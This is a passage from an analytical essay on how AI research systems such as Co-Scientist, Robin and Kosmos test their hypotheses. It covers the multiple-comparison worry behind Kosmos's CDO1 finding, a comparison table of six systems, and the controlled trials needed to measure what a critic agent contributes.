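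The support for CDO1 is also weaker than it looks because Kosmos had access to the same data and may have picked CDO1 because it correlated well. If the data cover 20,000 genes, about 78 would correlate at least as strongly, and a program that searched them all would be sure to find one. The hypothesis that Kosmos reported the best of many genes is a stronger rival than the hypothesis that CDO1 is a random gene. The simulation doesn't test this stronger rival, but new cell lines would.

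### Three questions, six answers

| System | Does any agent gain by finding a better rival? | Must the rival fit the data? | Does an experiment decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | No. Hypotheses gain points, agents don't | An agent reviews it against papers and databases | Not in the tournament, though laboratories later test some proposals |
| Robin | No | Later proposals use earlier results, with no fixed tolerance | Yes, between drugs, but not between explanations of why they work |
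| Albert | No | The Theorist reads the results, but no program checks the fit | Yes, in a simulated world |
| AutoResearchClaw | No. The Contrarian follows a prompt | No, but hypotheses must be testable | Yes, by running code, with agents interpreting the results |
| *Debate as Reward* | No. The model gains by matching a published idea | No | No |
| Kosmos audit | No. People supplied the rivals | Yes, random genes go through the same analysis | Existing data decide, with no new experiment |

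Every row of the second column is "no", so even good results from these systems can't count as evidence for training a rival generator. The audit did the most to weaken a favoured hypothesis, and its rival hypotheses came from people who were trying to find out whether Kosmos was wrong.

### What results without a control group can show

Robin's experiments can show that ripasudil increases phagocytosis because they compare treated cells with untreated ones. The system that proposes a drug is usually not compared with other ways of choosing drugs. Nobody knows what the same laboratory would have found by testing drugs suggested by a pharmacologist, an ordinary chatbot, or Robin without its ranking step.

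Some success is likely even without a critic. If a laboratory tests ten sensible drugs, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%. One of the ten will also be the most potent, however the drugs were chosen.

A success of this kind proves that a system can produce a hypothesis that survives a real test, but it doesn't give a success rate unless the researchers also report the failures. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the *Nature* papers on Co-Scientist and Robin both call for better access to negative and unpublished results. This is meant to help the systems, but it would also help readers judge them.

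To measure what a critic contributes, a laboratory would have to mix proposals from versions of the system with and without it, then test them without knowing which version produced each one. If the critic raised the success rate from 20% to 30%, the laboratory would need to test about 290 proposals from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few biology laboratories can run that many tests, though it is feasible in simulated worlds and machine-learning experiments.

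Even that trial would count a drug as a success if the hypothesis was wrong about why it worked. To find out whether the critic improves explanations, the laboratory would have to test each successful drug's proposed mechanism against the strongest rival mechanism anyone could find.
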